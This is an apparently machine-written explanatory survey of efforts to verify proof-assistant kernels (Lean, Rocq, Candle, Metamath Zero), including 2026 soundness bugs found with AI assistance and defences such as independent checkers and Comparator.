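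Lean's standard axioms include choice, which turns a proof that a type has a member into a member of that type. The axiom gives no method for computing this member, so an expression that uses it may never reach a final form such as 0 or succ n. Lean with choice therefore lacks canonicity, so the argument that Rocq is consistent if it normalises does not carry over to it.

Finally, no algorithm can decide every equality that Lean's rules allow. Given a program M, a search f can check whether M has halted by step n, returning 1 if it has and moving on to step n + 1 if it hasn't. Lean requires a proof that the search ends, so f takes such a proof, h, as a second input. Nobody can prove that every upward count ends, but a theorem may assume it, which makes f 0 h a well-typed expression.

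Each step of f requires h to have a particular form, from which f can extract a proof for the next step. Here h is only an assumption, but by proof irrelevance it equals a proof of that form. The rules therefore allow f to keep searching, and they make f 0 h equal to 1 exactly when M halts. An algorithm that decided all such equalities would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can.

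Lean's kernel avoids the endless search by waiting until h computes to the required form by itself, so it rejects some equalities that the rules allow. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean checkers, includes a case in which the official kernel accepts A = B and B = C but rejects A = C when it compares A and C directly. Although a checker for Lean can be sound, it cannot be complete in the way MetaRocq's checker is.

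### Carneiro's model

Mario Carneiro gave the standard consistency argument in his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. Like Harrison and Barras, he interpreted types as sets and terms as their elements.

As in Barras's model, a false proposition denotes the empty set and a true one denotes a set with a single element. All proofs of a true proposition therefore denote that element, as proof irrelevance requires. Each universe above the propositions denotes the collection of all sets that appear before some stage κ. If κ is inaccessible, this collection contains every set of functions between its members, so the universe is closed under function types. Higher universes use larger inaccessible cardinals. Lean's axiom of choice holds in the model because ZFC includes the axiom of choice.

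Carneiro then proved two facts:

- If e has type α, the element that e denotes belongs to the set that α denotes.
- If Lean's rules make two terms equal, they denote the same element.

Since False denotes the empty set, it has no proof.

Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it. Carneiro therefore needed ZFC with an axiom for each number n stating that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. If Lean could prove False, ZFC with enough inaccessibles would be inconsistent too.

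The model describes Lean as it was in 2019. Lean 4, a nearly complete rewrite, kept the kernel in C++ but added features to it, and Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean* (2026), identifies two that matter for the theory. One is nested inductive types, in which a constructor takes the new type wrapped inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
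```

Lean 3 translated such definitions into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel to make it faster. The kernel now creates a temporary type to replace `List Tree`, checks it together with `Tree`, and then removes the temporary type from the result. The 2019 model does not cover this procedure.

The other feature is eta for structures. If s is a pair, the kernel now treats s and (s.1, s.2) as equal. Users could always prove this equation, but the kernel did not previously apply it automatically. Carneiro believes the change causes no unsoundness. However, his original proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4 as a whole, although a 2023 thesis by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

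### Theorems that Lean shares with set theory

Carneiro's result is only about consistency. Bresolin and Mamino showed that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic.

"Infinitely many" here must mean Carneiro's list of axioms, one for each n, as it does in the proof. A single axiom stating that an infinite set of inaccessibles exists would be stronger, because set theory with that axiom could interpret all of Lean's universes at once and prove that Lean is consistent. Lean's consistency is a statement of arithmetic that Lean cannot prove if it is consistent, so the two theories would no longer prove the same statements.

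Suppose Lean proves a statement φ about natural numbers and sets of them. In Carneiro's model, φ holds of the set that Lean's type `Nat` denotes. Bresolin and Mamino show that this set, with its addition and multiplication, is a copy of the ordinary natural numbers, so set theory proves φ.

The other direction starts from Benjamin Werner's method for building sets inside type theory. A set consists of a type A and a set for each member of A. Two sets count as equal if every member of each equals some member of the other. With this definition, a set-theoretic proof of φ becomes a Lean proof that φ holds in Werner's model.

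The next step is to show that the numbers in the model correspond to `Nat`, which is not true of every model. Lean proves that ZFC is consistent, but it can also build a model of ZFC in which ZFC is inconsistent. The "numbers" in that model include one that appears to encode a proof of False, so facts about them don't carry over to `Nat`. Bresolin and Mamino matched the numbers in Werner's model with `Nat` one by one, and did the same for sets of numbers. They formalised this step in Lean, but the direction that uses Carneiro's model exists only on paper.

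Second-order arithmetic can express Fermat's Last Theorem and the twin prime conjecture. It can also express most statements about particular real functions, because sets of natural numbers can encode real numbers, but it cannot express a claim about every function from the real numbers to the real numbers. Bresolin and Mamino also follow the 2019 description of Lean's theory, so their theorem doesn't directly cover the features that Lean 4 added to its kernel.

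One proposal is to formalise Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a prover based on set theory. This could allow a program to translate Lean proofs into set-theoretic proofs that a very different system can check.

### Lean4Lean

Lean 4's redesign also made the external checkers for Lean 3 unusable. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean partly to replace them. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official kernel. Because it is written in Lean, he could try to prove it correct in Lean.

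Lean4Lean reads the files that Lean produces when it compiles a project, and checks every definition and theorem again. In Carneiro's tests, it was between 20 and 50 percent slower than the official C++ kernel. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and the libraries Mathlib depends on in 58.8 minutes, while the C++ kernel took 44.5. It can also check its own source code.

Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, doing the same things in the same order. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore also evidence about the official kernel, and most of the oddities Carneiro found while working on the proof exist in both. But this similarity makes Lean4Lean a poor independent check on the official kernel. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

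Carneiro made Lean4Lean stricter than the official kernel in a few places. Both checkers use the computer's own arithmetic for 15 functions on natural numbers, such as addition. The official kernel assumes that Lean's library defines these functions in the usual way. Lean4Lean first checks that a definition of addition satisfies a + 0 = a and a + succ n = succ (a + n), much as Candle's kernel requires theorems about "+". Someone could exploit the official kernel's missing check only by replacing Lean's basic library, and Lean's developers don't support doing that.

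Lean4Lean also rejects proofs that depend on running compiled code. Lean allows users to replace a function's compiled version with unrelated code, so Carneiro calls the feature "unsound by design". Mathlib avoids it.

### What Carneiro proved and what he conjectures

Carneiro first wrote down Lean's rules for a simplified language with six kinds of expression. The kernel's language has twelve, including stored numbers and local definitions, so he also defined how to translate it into the simplified one. For example, the stored number 3 becomes succ (succ (succ 0)).

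The rules define a single relation, "e and e′ are equal expressions of type α", and "e has type α" means that e equals itself at that type. Using one relation avoids separate, mutually dependent definitions of typing and equality, which Lean handles poorly, but the two still depend on each other within that relation.

The checker's functions call each other in complicated ways, but Carneiro found that four of them are enough to organise the whole proof. One infers types, two evaluate an expression just until its outermost part is visible, and one compares expressions. Each has a specification. For example, if the comparison function returns true for two well-typed expressions, they must be equal under the rules.

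Lean must be able to establish that a function terminates before anyone can reason about it, and the checker's functions do not always terminate. Carneiro therefore gave them a fuel limit of 1,000 nested calls. If the checker reaches the limit, it reports an error instead of accepting its input. This never happens when it checks Mathlib. The correctness proof is by induction on the remaining fuel. It shows that if all calls with less fuel meet their specifications, the current call does too.

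The table shows the position in the published version.

| Statement or part | Status |
|---|---|
| Adding unused assumptions, or replacing a variable by an expression of its type, preserves typing | Proved |
| The type of a well-typed expression is itself a well-formed type | Proved |
| The four main functions meet their specifications, for a fixed collection of earlier definitions | Proved, apart from the gaps below |
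| Unique typing, definitional inversion and strengthening | Conjectured |
| Inductive types and access to the fields of a structure | Implemented, not verified |
| Adding a new definition or theorem to the collection | Implemented, not verified |
| Lean's consistency relative to set theory | Not formalised |

Unique typing means that if an expression has types α and β, then α and β are equal. The analogous fact for Rocq is the existence of principal types. Lean4Lean needs unique typing because it records which expressions it has found equal, and if it has found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treats a and c as equal. The rules justify this only if both comparisons were made at the same type, which unique typing guarantees.

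Definitional inversion includes injectivity, the property of function types that MetaRocq's proofs also rely on, and the property that a universe never equals a function type. Strengthening means that removing an unused assumption doesn't change which expressions are equal. Carneiro notes that MetaRocq's developers found a bug in Rocq when they worked on the corresponding property.

Carneiro's thesis presented unique typing and definitional inversion as theorems, but while formalising them he found an error in the proof. The proof gave each derivation a level in order to separate typing from equality. It works only if replacing a variable in a derivation of level i with an expression whose derivation has level j gives a result of level max(i, j), but in general the result has level i + j.

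Carneiro still believes both statements are true. The consistency argument holds despite the error because the thesis also contains a way to build the model without unique typing. But the proof that Lean4Lean follows the rules depends on these properties in some form.

The gap for inductive types is larger. Lean generates a function called a recursor for each inductive type, and all recursion on that type goes through it. For natural numbers, the recursor takes a value z for 0 and a function s for the successor case, and computes as follows:

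rec z s 0 = z

rec z s (succ n) = s n (rec z s n)

Lean's kernel uses recursors, so it doesn't need a guard checker like Rocq's. But generating the right recursor for a nested type is complicated, and Carneiro has not yet specified what that recursor should be. The kernel bug of July 2026, which Lean4Lean also had, was in the handling of nested types.

Besides closing these gaps, Carneiro plans to formalise the consistency argument, with large cardinals as an explicit assumption. Nobody had done this by the beginning of 2026, according to the POPL talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

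### A bug found by a failed proof

The unfinished verification has exposed a soundness bug in Lean. Lean represents a variable that belongs to an enclosing function as a number, which counts outwards to that function. It stores the range of these numbers with each expression. If the stored value is 0, the expression uses no variables from outside, so the kernel can, for example, simplify (λx. c) a to c without searching c for x.

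Lean kept this value in a 20-bit field, which can hold numbers up to about a million. When the code detected a larger number, it printed an error message and continued with the default value, 0. The kernel would then treat an expression with a very distant variable as if it had none.

Carneiro noticed this when he could not prove that the simplification was always correct. He worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit that uses the same fault in Lean's code for universe levels. The exploit applies the function max(0, –) 2²⁴ times to a universe-level variable u. The result always equals u, since no level is below 0, but it is nested so deeply that the stored data overflows and Lean treats it as containing no variable. The kernel can then be made to accept that two different levels are equal, and that the universe of propositions is the same as the universe of ordinary types.

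The type of truth values, `Bool`, would become a proposition, with true and false as two of its proofs. Proof irrelevance would then make true equal to false, which is a contradiction.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed this bug, because nobody writes levels nested 16 million deep. Lean's developers fixed it by making the program crash on overflow, so the wrong value can no longer reach the kernel.

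The fix left a problem for Carneiro's proof, which has to assume that the stored value always equals the true one. Lean can prove that the stored value is always below 2²⁰, while the true value has no limit, so the assumption contradicts Lean's own definitions. In principle, any statement follows from it, including the correctness of Lean4Lean. Carneiro points out that the program can never reach an expression for which the two values differ. This makes the proof persuasive to somebody who reads how it uses the assumption, but Lean's acceptance of the proof does not by itself establish that Lean4Lean is correct.

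### Other checkers written in Lean

According to Breitner (2026), the Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February 2026. Breitner had contributed mini, a deliberately simple checker written in Lean. By late November the arena listed 36 entries, seven of them written in Lean. The table gives the results for five of these on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The fourth column also counts crashes and timeouts.

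| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| ind-models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 min |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| metalean-fast | 5 | 1 | 6 | Rejected |
| metalean-slow | 4 | 0 | 65 | Declined |

These scores describe how the checkers behave on particular files, so a perfect score does not prove that a checker is sound. Con-leche also has the consistency proof by Claude that de Moura reported. By Gödel's theorem, if Lean is consistent, this proof must either assume something that Lean cannot prove or apply to a checker that accepts less than Lean's full theory.

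Two of the tests that con-leche declines involve local definitions, and another two try to derive False from functions that Lean has exempted from some of its usual checks. Con-leche also declines a large file called cedar, which the official kernel accepts. Declining is safe because the user gets no theorem, but anyone who needs those features has to rely on another checker.

The Arena also has a 669 MB test file named con-leche. The con-leche checker accepts it in about a minute and a half, and Lean4Lean accepts it in six minutes. If the file holds the con-leche project's own proofs, as the name suggests, con-leche has checked the argument for its own correctness. Lean4Lean's acceptance is better evidence, because a fault in con-leche could not have influenced it.

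The two metalean checkers' most serious errors are accepting invalid proofs. All of these errors occur in tests of nested inductive types, a part of the theory that Lean4Lean's proofs do not yet cover.

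## What still has to be trusted after the strongest proofs

Even a finished proof about Lean4Lean would leave Lean's compiler and the computer's hardware unverified. Milawa and Candle have complete proofs that extend down to machine code, but their users still have to trust several other programs.

| Project | Host prover | Logical assumption | Lowest level reached | Other unverified code | Way round Gödel |
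|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa on Jitawa | HOL4 | None beyond HOL4's logic | x86-64 machine code | C start-up program; C routines for input and output | HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's |
| CakeML | HOL4 | None beyond HOL4's logic | Machine code; processor design for Silver | Start-up code; assembler and linker; calls to outside code | The theorem is about compilation and doesn't imply consistency |
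| Candle | HOL4 | A model of Zermelo's set theory, for the step from "derivable" to "true" | x86-64 machine code | As for CakeML, plus the code that prepares new machine code to run | Set theory is a hypothesis |
| MetaRocq | Rocq | Normalisation; facts about the guard checker | A function in Rocq, with partial proofs about its translation to OCaml | Guard checker; plugin; Malfunction and OCaml compilers | Normalisation is an axiom |
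| Lean4Lean | Lean | Unique typing and other conjectures | A function in Lean, partly verified | Inductive types; adding definitions; Lean's compiler and runtime | The proofs only compare the code with Lean's rules |

The prover that checks a correctness proof still has to be trusted. Milawa's proof was checked in HOL4, a separate program, so a bug in Milawa's kernel could not have helped the proof pass. MetaRocq and Lean4Lean lack this separation, because their proofs about Rocq and Lean are checked in Rocq and Lean themselves.

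All three projects' proofs rest on logical assumptions. Candle needs set theory only to show that its theorems are true. Lean4Lean relies on conjectures, perhaps temporarily, since Carneiro hopes to prove them. MetaRocq must always assume normalisation for Rocq's full theory, unless that theory is inconsistent.

*Metamath Zero* lists five levels at which a correctness proof can stop: a mathematical version of the code, the code itself in a formally defined language, machine code, the processor's logic gates, and the manufacturing process. MetaRocq and Lean4Lean work mainly with mathematical functions. Milawa and Candle reach machine code, and CakeML reaches the design of one processor, but none of these projects covers manufacturing.

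Systems differ greatly in how much other unverified code they rely on. Jitawa needs only a short C start-up program and a few standard C routines, while MetaRocq leaves part of the kernel unverified and relies on the whole OCaml compiler.

Myreen and Davis got around Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by using a stronger host system, while the theorems about Candle and MetaRocq depend on an extra assumption. CakeML and Lean4Lean need neither, because their theorems are about code.

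### The host prover

Abrahamsson and colleagues used HOL4 for all their proofs about Candle, so anyone who relies on those proofs has to trust HOL4's unverified kernel and Poly/ML, the unverified system that runs it.

One precaution is to replay the proof in another prover. Myreen and Davis mention that HOL provers can check each other's proofs through the OpenTheory format, but in 2015 they reported that such methods worked poorly on proofs of tens of thousands of lines. CakeML's proofs, on which Candle depends, are longer than that, and a replay would also have to repeat the compilation done inside the logic.

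If the second prover is Isabelle/HOL, its kernel differs from HOL4's, but both provers run on Poly/ML, so a fault in Poly/ML could affect both. HOL Light avoids this problem because it runs on OCaml. A replay in either prover would test whether HOL4 had applied the rules correctly, but it would not detect an error in the x86 model, because the second prover would import the same model.

Candle could, in principle, replay its own correctness proof, which would be a useful test of HOL4. If HOL4 had made an invalid substitution at one step, the replay would fail there unless Candle made a matching mistake. Like any self-check, the replay would not show that Candle is sound.

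HOL Light could provide the same test, so Candle's verification adds little for this purpose. If HOL4 has accepted a false theorem about Candle, nobody can rely on that theorem when judging the replay. Carneiro also noted in his 2022 thesis that Candle could not handle many idioms in the CakeML compiler's correctness proof.

### The processor

A theorem about machine code needs a mathematical definition of what each instruction does, and real instruction sets are large. Carneiro's thesis, also called *Metamath Zero*, cites a count of about 1,500 instruction classes for x86.

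*Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes a processor model made for verifying a proof checker, which needs only about 25 instructions. If a program reaches an instruction outside the model, the model has no next step, so nobody can prove that the program finishes successfully. Leaving an instruction out is therefore safe, but describing one incorrectly is not.

A proof cannot reveal an incorrect description, as Myreen and Davis found when they first ran Jitawa, but testing can. A tester runs an instruction on a real chip and in the model from the same starting state, then compares the registers and memory. This covers only the states the tester tries. In 2022, CakeML's developers published work validating their Arm model against an authoritative specification of the instruction set. Users then have to trust that the specification is correct and that Arm chips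 follow it.

In 2019 the project extended its proofs to hardware with Silver, a small processor that its members designed and verified. For a CakeML program running on Silver, the guarantee extends from the source code to the processor's design. *Metamath Zero* notes that the design can run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. The guarantee does not cover the FPGA itself or the tools that turn the design into a configuration. Candle runs only on x86-64, so it cannot use Silver.

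Carneiro deliberately stopped at machine code because a proof about a chip's design helps only people who have that chip, and most consumer processor designs are secret. He also imagines a sceptic who receives a custom processor along with a proof. The sender might have put a backdoor in the processor, so using it is riskier than using an Intel chip that many other people have tested.

### The operating system and the loader

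A verified program depends on the operating system's loader to copy it into memory. Milawa and CakeML also depend on the start-up code and tools listed in the table.

Metamath C, a language that Carneiro designed for verified programs, removes some of these dependencies. Its compiler produces a complete Linux executable, which makes system calls directly for input and output. Carneiro's model includes a simple version of the executable file format, so his theorem can start from the file instead of from code already in memory. The loader still has to behave as the model describes.

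The operating system must also protect the program while it runs. Linux normally prevents one process from changing another's memory, but a process with debugging permission can do so. Such a process could overwrite the checker's answer about the lift theorem even if every instruction in the checker were correct. A checker running without an operating system would avoid this risk but would still depend on the computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.

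### Parsing and printing

A kernel stores formulas as data structures, while people read them as text. Pollack asked how someone could believe a famous theorem after receiving only computer files said to contain its proof. The reader needs a trustworthy checker and must also know which statement it checked.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes how Freek Wiedijk developed this concern into the idea of Pollack-inconsistency. A prover is Pollack-inconsistent if it cannot correctly read back the formulas it prints. Wiedijk found that all the proof assistants of the time were affected to some extent.

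Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, gives a harmless example. Ordinary HOL Light doesn't allow a user to define the same constant twice. Wiedijk built a version in which users can undo a definition and make a new one. A user can define X as 0, undo the definition, and define X as 1. The screen then shows both of these theorems:

⊢ X = 0

⊢ X = 1

The theorems look contradictory, but the kernel stores each constant with its definition and treats the two constants as different. It will not combine the theorems to prove 0 = 1, so the system remains consistent. The display could still mislead the lift manufacturer. If an engineer proves a theorem about "moving" and then changes the definition of that word, the old theorem is still correct for the old definition, but the printed formula does not show which definition it uses.

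Unusual names cause similar trouble. In an example adapted from *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), a natural-number variable has the string `n<0 ∧ 0` as its name. Every natural number is at least 0, so the kernel can prove this about the variable. The theorem then appears as

⊢ n<0 ∧ 0 ≥ 0

which a reader will take to mean "n is less than 0, and 0 is at least 0". No natural number is less than 0, so a true theorem looks false.

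The display can also omit types. For example, Isabelle might print `([], [])` for a pair of empty lists whose elements have the same unspecified type. When it reads the text back, it allows the two lists to have different types, which gives a more general term than the original. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) studies how to add type annotations that prevent this, with machine-checked proofs that AI agents helped to write.

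Parsing a printed theorem and getting the original formula back is a useful test, but it does not guarantee that the display is faithful. A printer that swapped "true" and "false" would pass if the parser swapped them back. Candle reduces the risk by printing theorems in an explicit but ugly notation on its reserved channel. Milawa's ordinary interface lets users skip proofs and add any axiom, so they should rely only on the verified system's later check of the saved proof.

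### Metamath Zero

For Metamath Zero, Carneiro designed a proof checker and proof format small enough to specify and verify down to machine code, rather than verifying a large existing prover. The checker is also meant to be fast and to accept whatever axioms its users choose.

Its predecessor, Metamath, is a proof language that Norman Megill developed in 1990. Its main operation is to replace variables in a known theorem with other expressions. This is so simple that programmers have written at least 17 checkers for it. But Metamath stores formulas as strings of symbols, and leaves users to make sure that each string has only one meaning. Carneiro shows how a contradiction can arise if they omit the parentheses around implications. Write F for False, and start from the axiom p → (q → p):

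1. Put F for p and F → F for q. The result is F → ((F → F) → F), which is true.
2. Without parentheses, this is the string F → F → F → F.
3. The same string can also mean (F → (F → F)) → F.
4. The axiom proves F → (F → F), by putting F for both p and q.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together prove F.

Metamath Zero stores each formula as a tree, which fixes its structure, so the change of meaning at step 3 is impossible.

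A user gives the checker a readable text file that contains the axioms and the theorems to prove, and a binary file that contains the proofs. The checker reports success or failure. Users have to read and understand the text file, but they don't have to trust the proof file or the larger program that produced it.

This design also helps with the display problem. The checker reads the same text file as the user, and its correctness theorem covers how it parses that text. The user still needs a text editor that displays the file faithfully.

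The planned correctness theorem has two parts. If Linux loads the checker properly:

- the checker always finishes, whatever text file it receives;
- if it reports success, the text is a valid specification and every theorem in it follows from its axioms.

The theorem holds whatever bytes the proof file contains, even if an attacker chose them. It also allows the checker to fail at any time, so, as with CakeML, users need to see the checker succeed on real proofs.

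Carneiro wants to prove all this in Peano arithmetic, a much weaker theory than the logics of HOL4, Rocq or Lean. Peano arithmetic is strong enough because the program, its memory and any particular proof are finite, so numbers can encode them. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it would show only that accepted theorems follow from the axioms in the file, not that those axioms are consistent. If a user supplied contradictory axioms, a correct checker would accept a proof of False from them.

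Carneiro reached speed as one of his first goals. The 2019 paper reports that the checker processed more than 34,000 proofs from Metamath's main library in about 0.2 seconds, with less than 1 MB of memory. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a separate checker for the same format that can run in a web browser.

Carneiro has also finished the formal descriptions of the proof language and the part of x86 he needs. Among other things, he proved that the x86 model never decodes the same bytes as two different instructions. Checking the model's 46 instruction formats against each other would have meant 2,116 cases, so he split the formats into smaller groups by individual bits, much as a processor does.

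For the checker itself, Carneiro has built much of a compiler for Metamath C. Unlike CakeML's compiler, which its developers proved correct for every program, Carneiro's is meant to produce a separate proof for each program it compiles. The small checker can then check that proof, so a bug in the compiler would not put the result at risk.

The proof of Metamath Zero's main theorem is unfinished. The 2022 thesis lists the supporting theorems about the assembler and compiler as work in progress, and in July 2026 the project's repository still said the correctness proof would come eventually. Metamath Zero has a smaller and clearer target than Candle, but Candle's end-to-end theorem is already proved.

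### Provers that verify one another

Carneiro hopes that the major provers will eventually verify one another. With n provers, this would take n² correctness proofs if people wrote each one separately. But if prover A has a proof that a checker is correct, a translator could turn it into a proof for prover B. Because translators can work in sequence, n correctness proofs and roughly n translators would be enough.

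Translation between proof assistants already works for some mathematics. Carneiro used Metamath's library to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a result about prime numbers, in Lean. He had to show that Metamath's natural numbers correspond to Lean's, but needed very little else from Lean's library.

A circle of provers cannot show that all their logics are consistent. Suppose A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A), and both logics meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem. A can then argue as follows:

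1. Suppose A's logic proves False.
2. That proof is finite, so B can check it and prove that A is inconsistent.
3. B also proves Con(A), so B is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts Con(B), which A has already proved. Therefore A is consistent.

If two provers, A and B, each prove the other consistent, then each can also prove its own consistency, so both must be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Without extra assumptions, consistent provers can therefore verify one another only in a narrower sense, such as showing that each kernel's code follows its written rules.

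Having two provers verify each other does not establish that either is sound, because provers that accepted every proof would also accept proofs of each other's correctness. Carneiro acknowledges that self-verification is circular in this way. He argues that people must eventually inspect something directly, which is easier if it is small.

Suppose the lift manufacturer worries that prover A has a bug. It could have prover B check the lift theorem too, so that a false theorem would get through only if both provers accepted it. Or it could have B check a proof that A's code is correct. A false lift theorem would then get through only if A had a relevant bug and B had accepted a false theorem about A. Either way, both provers would have to fail, but with the second option B needs to check A only once, however many theorems A checks later.

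Having A verify B as well means that each has verified the other, but this gives the manufacturer little extra protection because A might be faulty and might wrongly approve B.

The best argument for mutual verification is that verification exposes bugs, as it did in Milawa, Rocq and Lean. Verifying B as well as A means somebody examines B's code in the same detail, whereas rechecking a finished theorem in B tests only the parts of B's kernel that the theorem uses.

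A single host could check all these correctness proofs, but a bug in that host could then undermine every one of them. Using several hosts reduces this risk if they are different, but two provers that share a compiler or an x86 model can both fail because of the same bug. Mutual verification therefore offers more than rechecking individual theorems, but the benefit comes from the separate correctness proofs and the variety of hosts, and very little comes from arranging the verifications in a circle.

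## Kernel bugs found with AI, and independent checkers as a defence

Checking a theorem with a second program helps only if the two programs don't fail on the same input. In 2026, AI models began to find inputs that make kernels fail, and two kernels wrongly accepted one of these inputs.

### The record before 2026

Sozeau and colleagues put the rate for Coq at about one critical bug a year. Coq's own list of critical bugs goes back to version 8.0 and includes a section for unfixed bugs. By contrast, Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 then added kernel features, such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and nested inductive types, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

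Carneiro explains that ordinary tests rarely catch such bugs because the bugs tend to be in places where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, and so wrote no test. The number of known bugs therefore depends partly on how hard people look for them. Paulson responded to Lean's problems by pointing out that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and that somebody might find "a new and monstrous bug" in it tomorrow.

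### Stérin's experiment

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, guided by hints from experts, to search several kernels for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, in Rust.

Stérin cautioned that the hints were better for some systems than for others, so the counts do not rank the kernels by safety. Claude found no bugs in official Lean, but this is weak evidence that its kernel is sound. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory (Brossard, 2026), lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected by a bug that became known in July, so the kernel already had that bug when Claude examined it.

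Several of Rocq's recent problems involve the guard checker, the part of the kernel that rejects recursive functions such as boom. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Brossard with finding one of them. If a recursive function passes itself to an ordinary definition, the guard checker checks that definition for forbidden calls, but it failed to do so when the function passed itself to a second recursive function. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes another bug, still present in Rocq 9.2.0. The guard checker records which parts of an input count as smaller, and it continued using this record after a program had used an equality between types to change the input's type.

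### Two Lean bugs in July

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean reads the file and can generate definitions and proofs. They can also send definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the checks Lean applies to ordinary source code. This should be harmless, because the kernel is supposed to reject anything invalid.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). When the kernel checks an argument of the form "if p, then q", it uses a variable to stand for a proof of p, and that variable makes sense only within the argument. The kernel checked that finished definitions and theorems contained no leftover variables, but it didn't check opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. A leftover variable could make an assumption available outside the argument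 that introduced it. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take a number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this but had not proved it. Lean and nanoda both accepted Kumar's proof, and Lean listed no extra axioms.

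On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura and his colleagues posted a fix an hour later. The bug was in the step that replaces the inner type of a nested definition with a temporary one. If the inner type was `Tagged t`, where t is a label that none of the type's constructors uses, the label did not appear in the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it. A metaprogram could use a meaningless expression as the label and derive a contradiction from the resulting definition.

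Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a field out of a record also names the record's type, and nanoda did not check that the name was correct. Kumar's proof placed an expression with a wrong name in the position that Lean's kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

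Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. Brossard quotes de Moura's forecast that this will keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Brossard treats the bug as a security vulnerability and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. Some certification schemes for smart cards, aircraft and military systems accept formal proofs as evidence. If the lift manufacturer's software depended on a library from a malicious supplier, a metaprogram in that library could forge the safety proof when the manufacturer built the project.

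### More bugs from OpenAI's models

The reports prompted a wider review of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, along with other changes that make the kernel stricter. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False that the company's internal models had found. Lean's developers fixed them in August.

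The Lean kernel cached which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even though a direct comparison could return "no". The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that a carefully built input could use this to create a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault.

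Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let a program extract data from a proof. Otherwise someone could take two proofs that some floor has its doors open, one naming floor 1 and the other floor 2, and conclude that 1 = 2. The kernel has a test for whether something is a proposition. When the test could not finish computing a type, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, which disabled the protection. The developers first fixed the test, then found that another part of the kernel contained a copy of the old version.

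**An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none remain. The counter is a signed 32-bit number, so it overflows at about two billion references. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could force an overflow and make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed.

The developers also found that their Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and that this version had bugs that could produce wrong results. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that Selsam's three bugs require a deliberately constructed input. These bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a mathematician who only compiles her own work.

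### The string-function flaw

Ilunga and colleagues found the string flaw behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a similar AI-assisted search, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. When the function is used to extract one byte at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Evaluating the same expression both ways therefore "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

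The compiled result entered the proof through `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and records the answer as an axiom. The kernel correctly confirmed that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that false axiom. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have revealed it. By contrast, the list for Kumar's Collatz proof showed nothing unusual, because the kernel itself had accepted an invalid step.

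### Comparator and exported proofs

Blue check marks in an editor are poor evidence when the author of the file might be dishonest. A metaprogram can change what `theorem` means, so a file that appears to prove the lift theorem might register only 1 + 1 = 2. A metaprogram can also write to the disk, and might alter the copy of Lean that checks the file.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for such files. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the main idea:

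1. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator processes the untrusted solution in a sandbox, which is meant to keep its code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data, which cannot run code.
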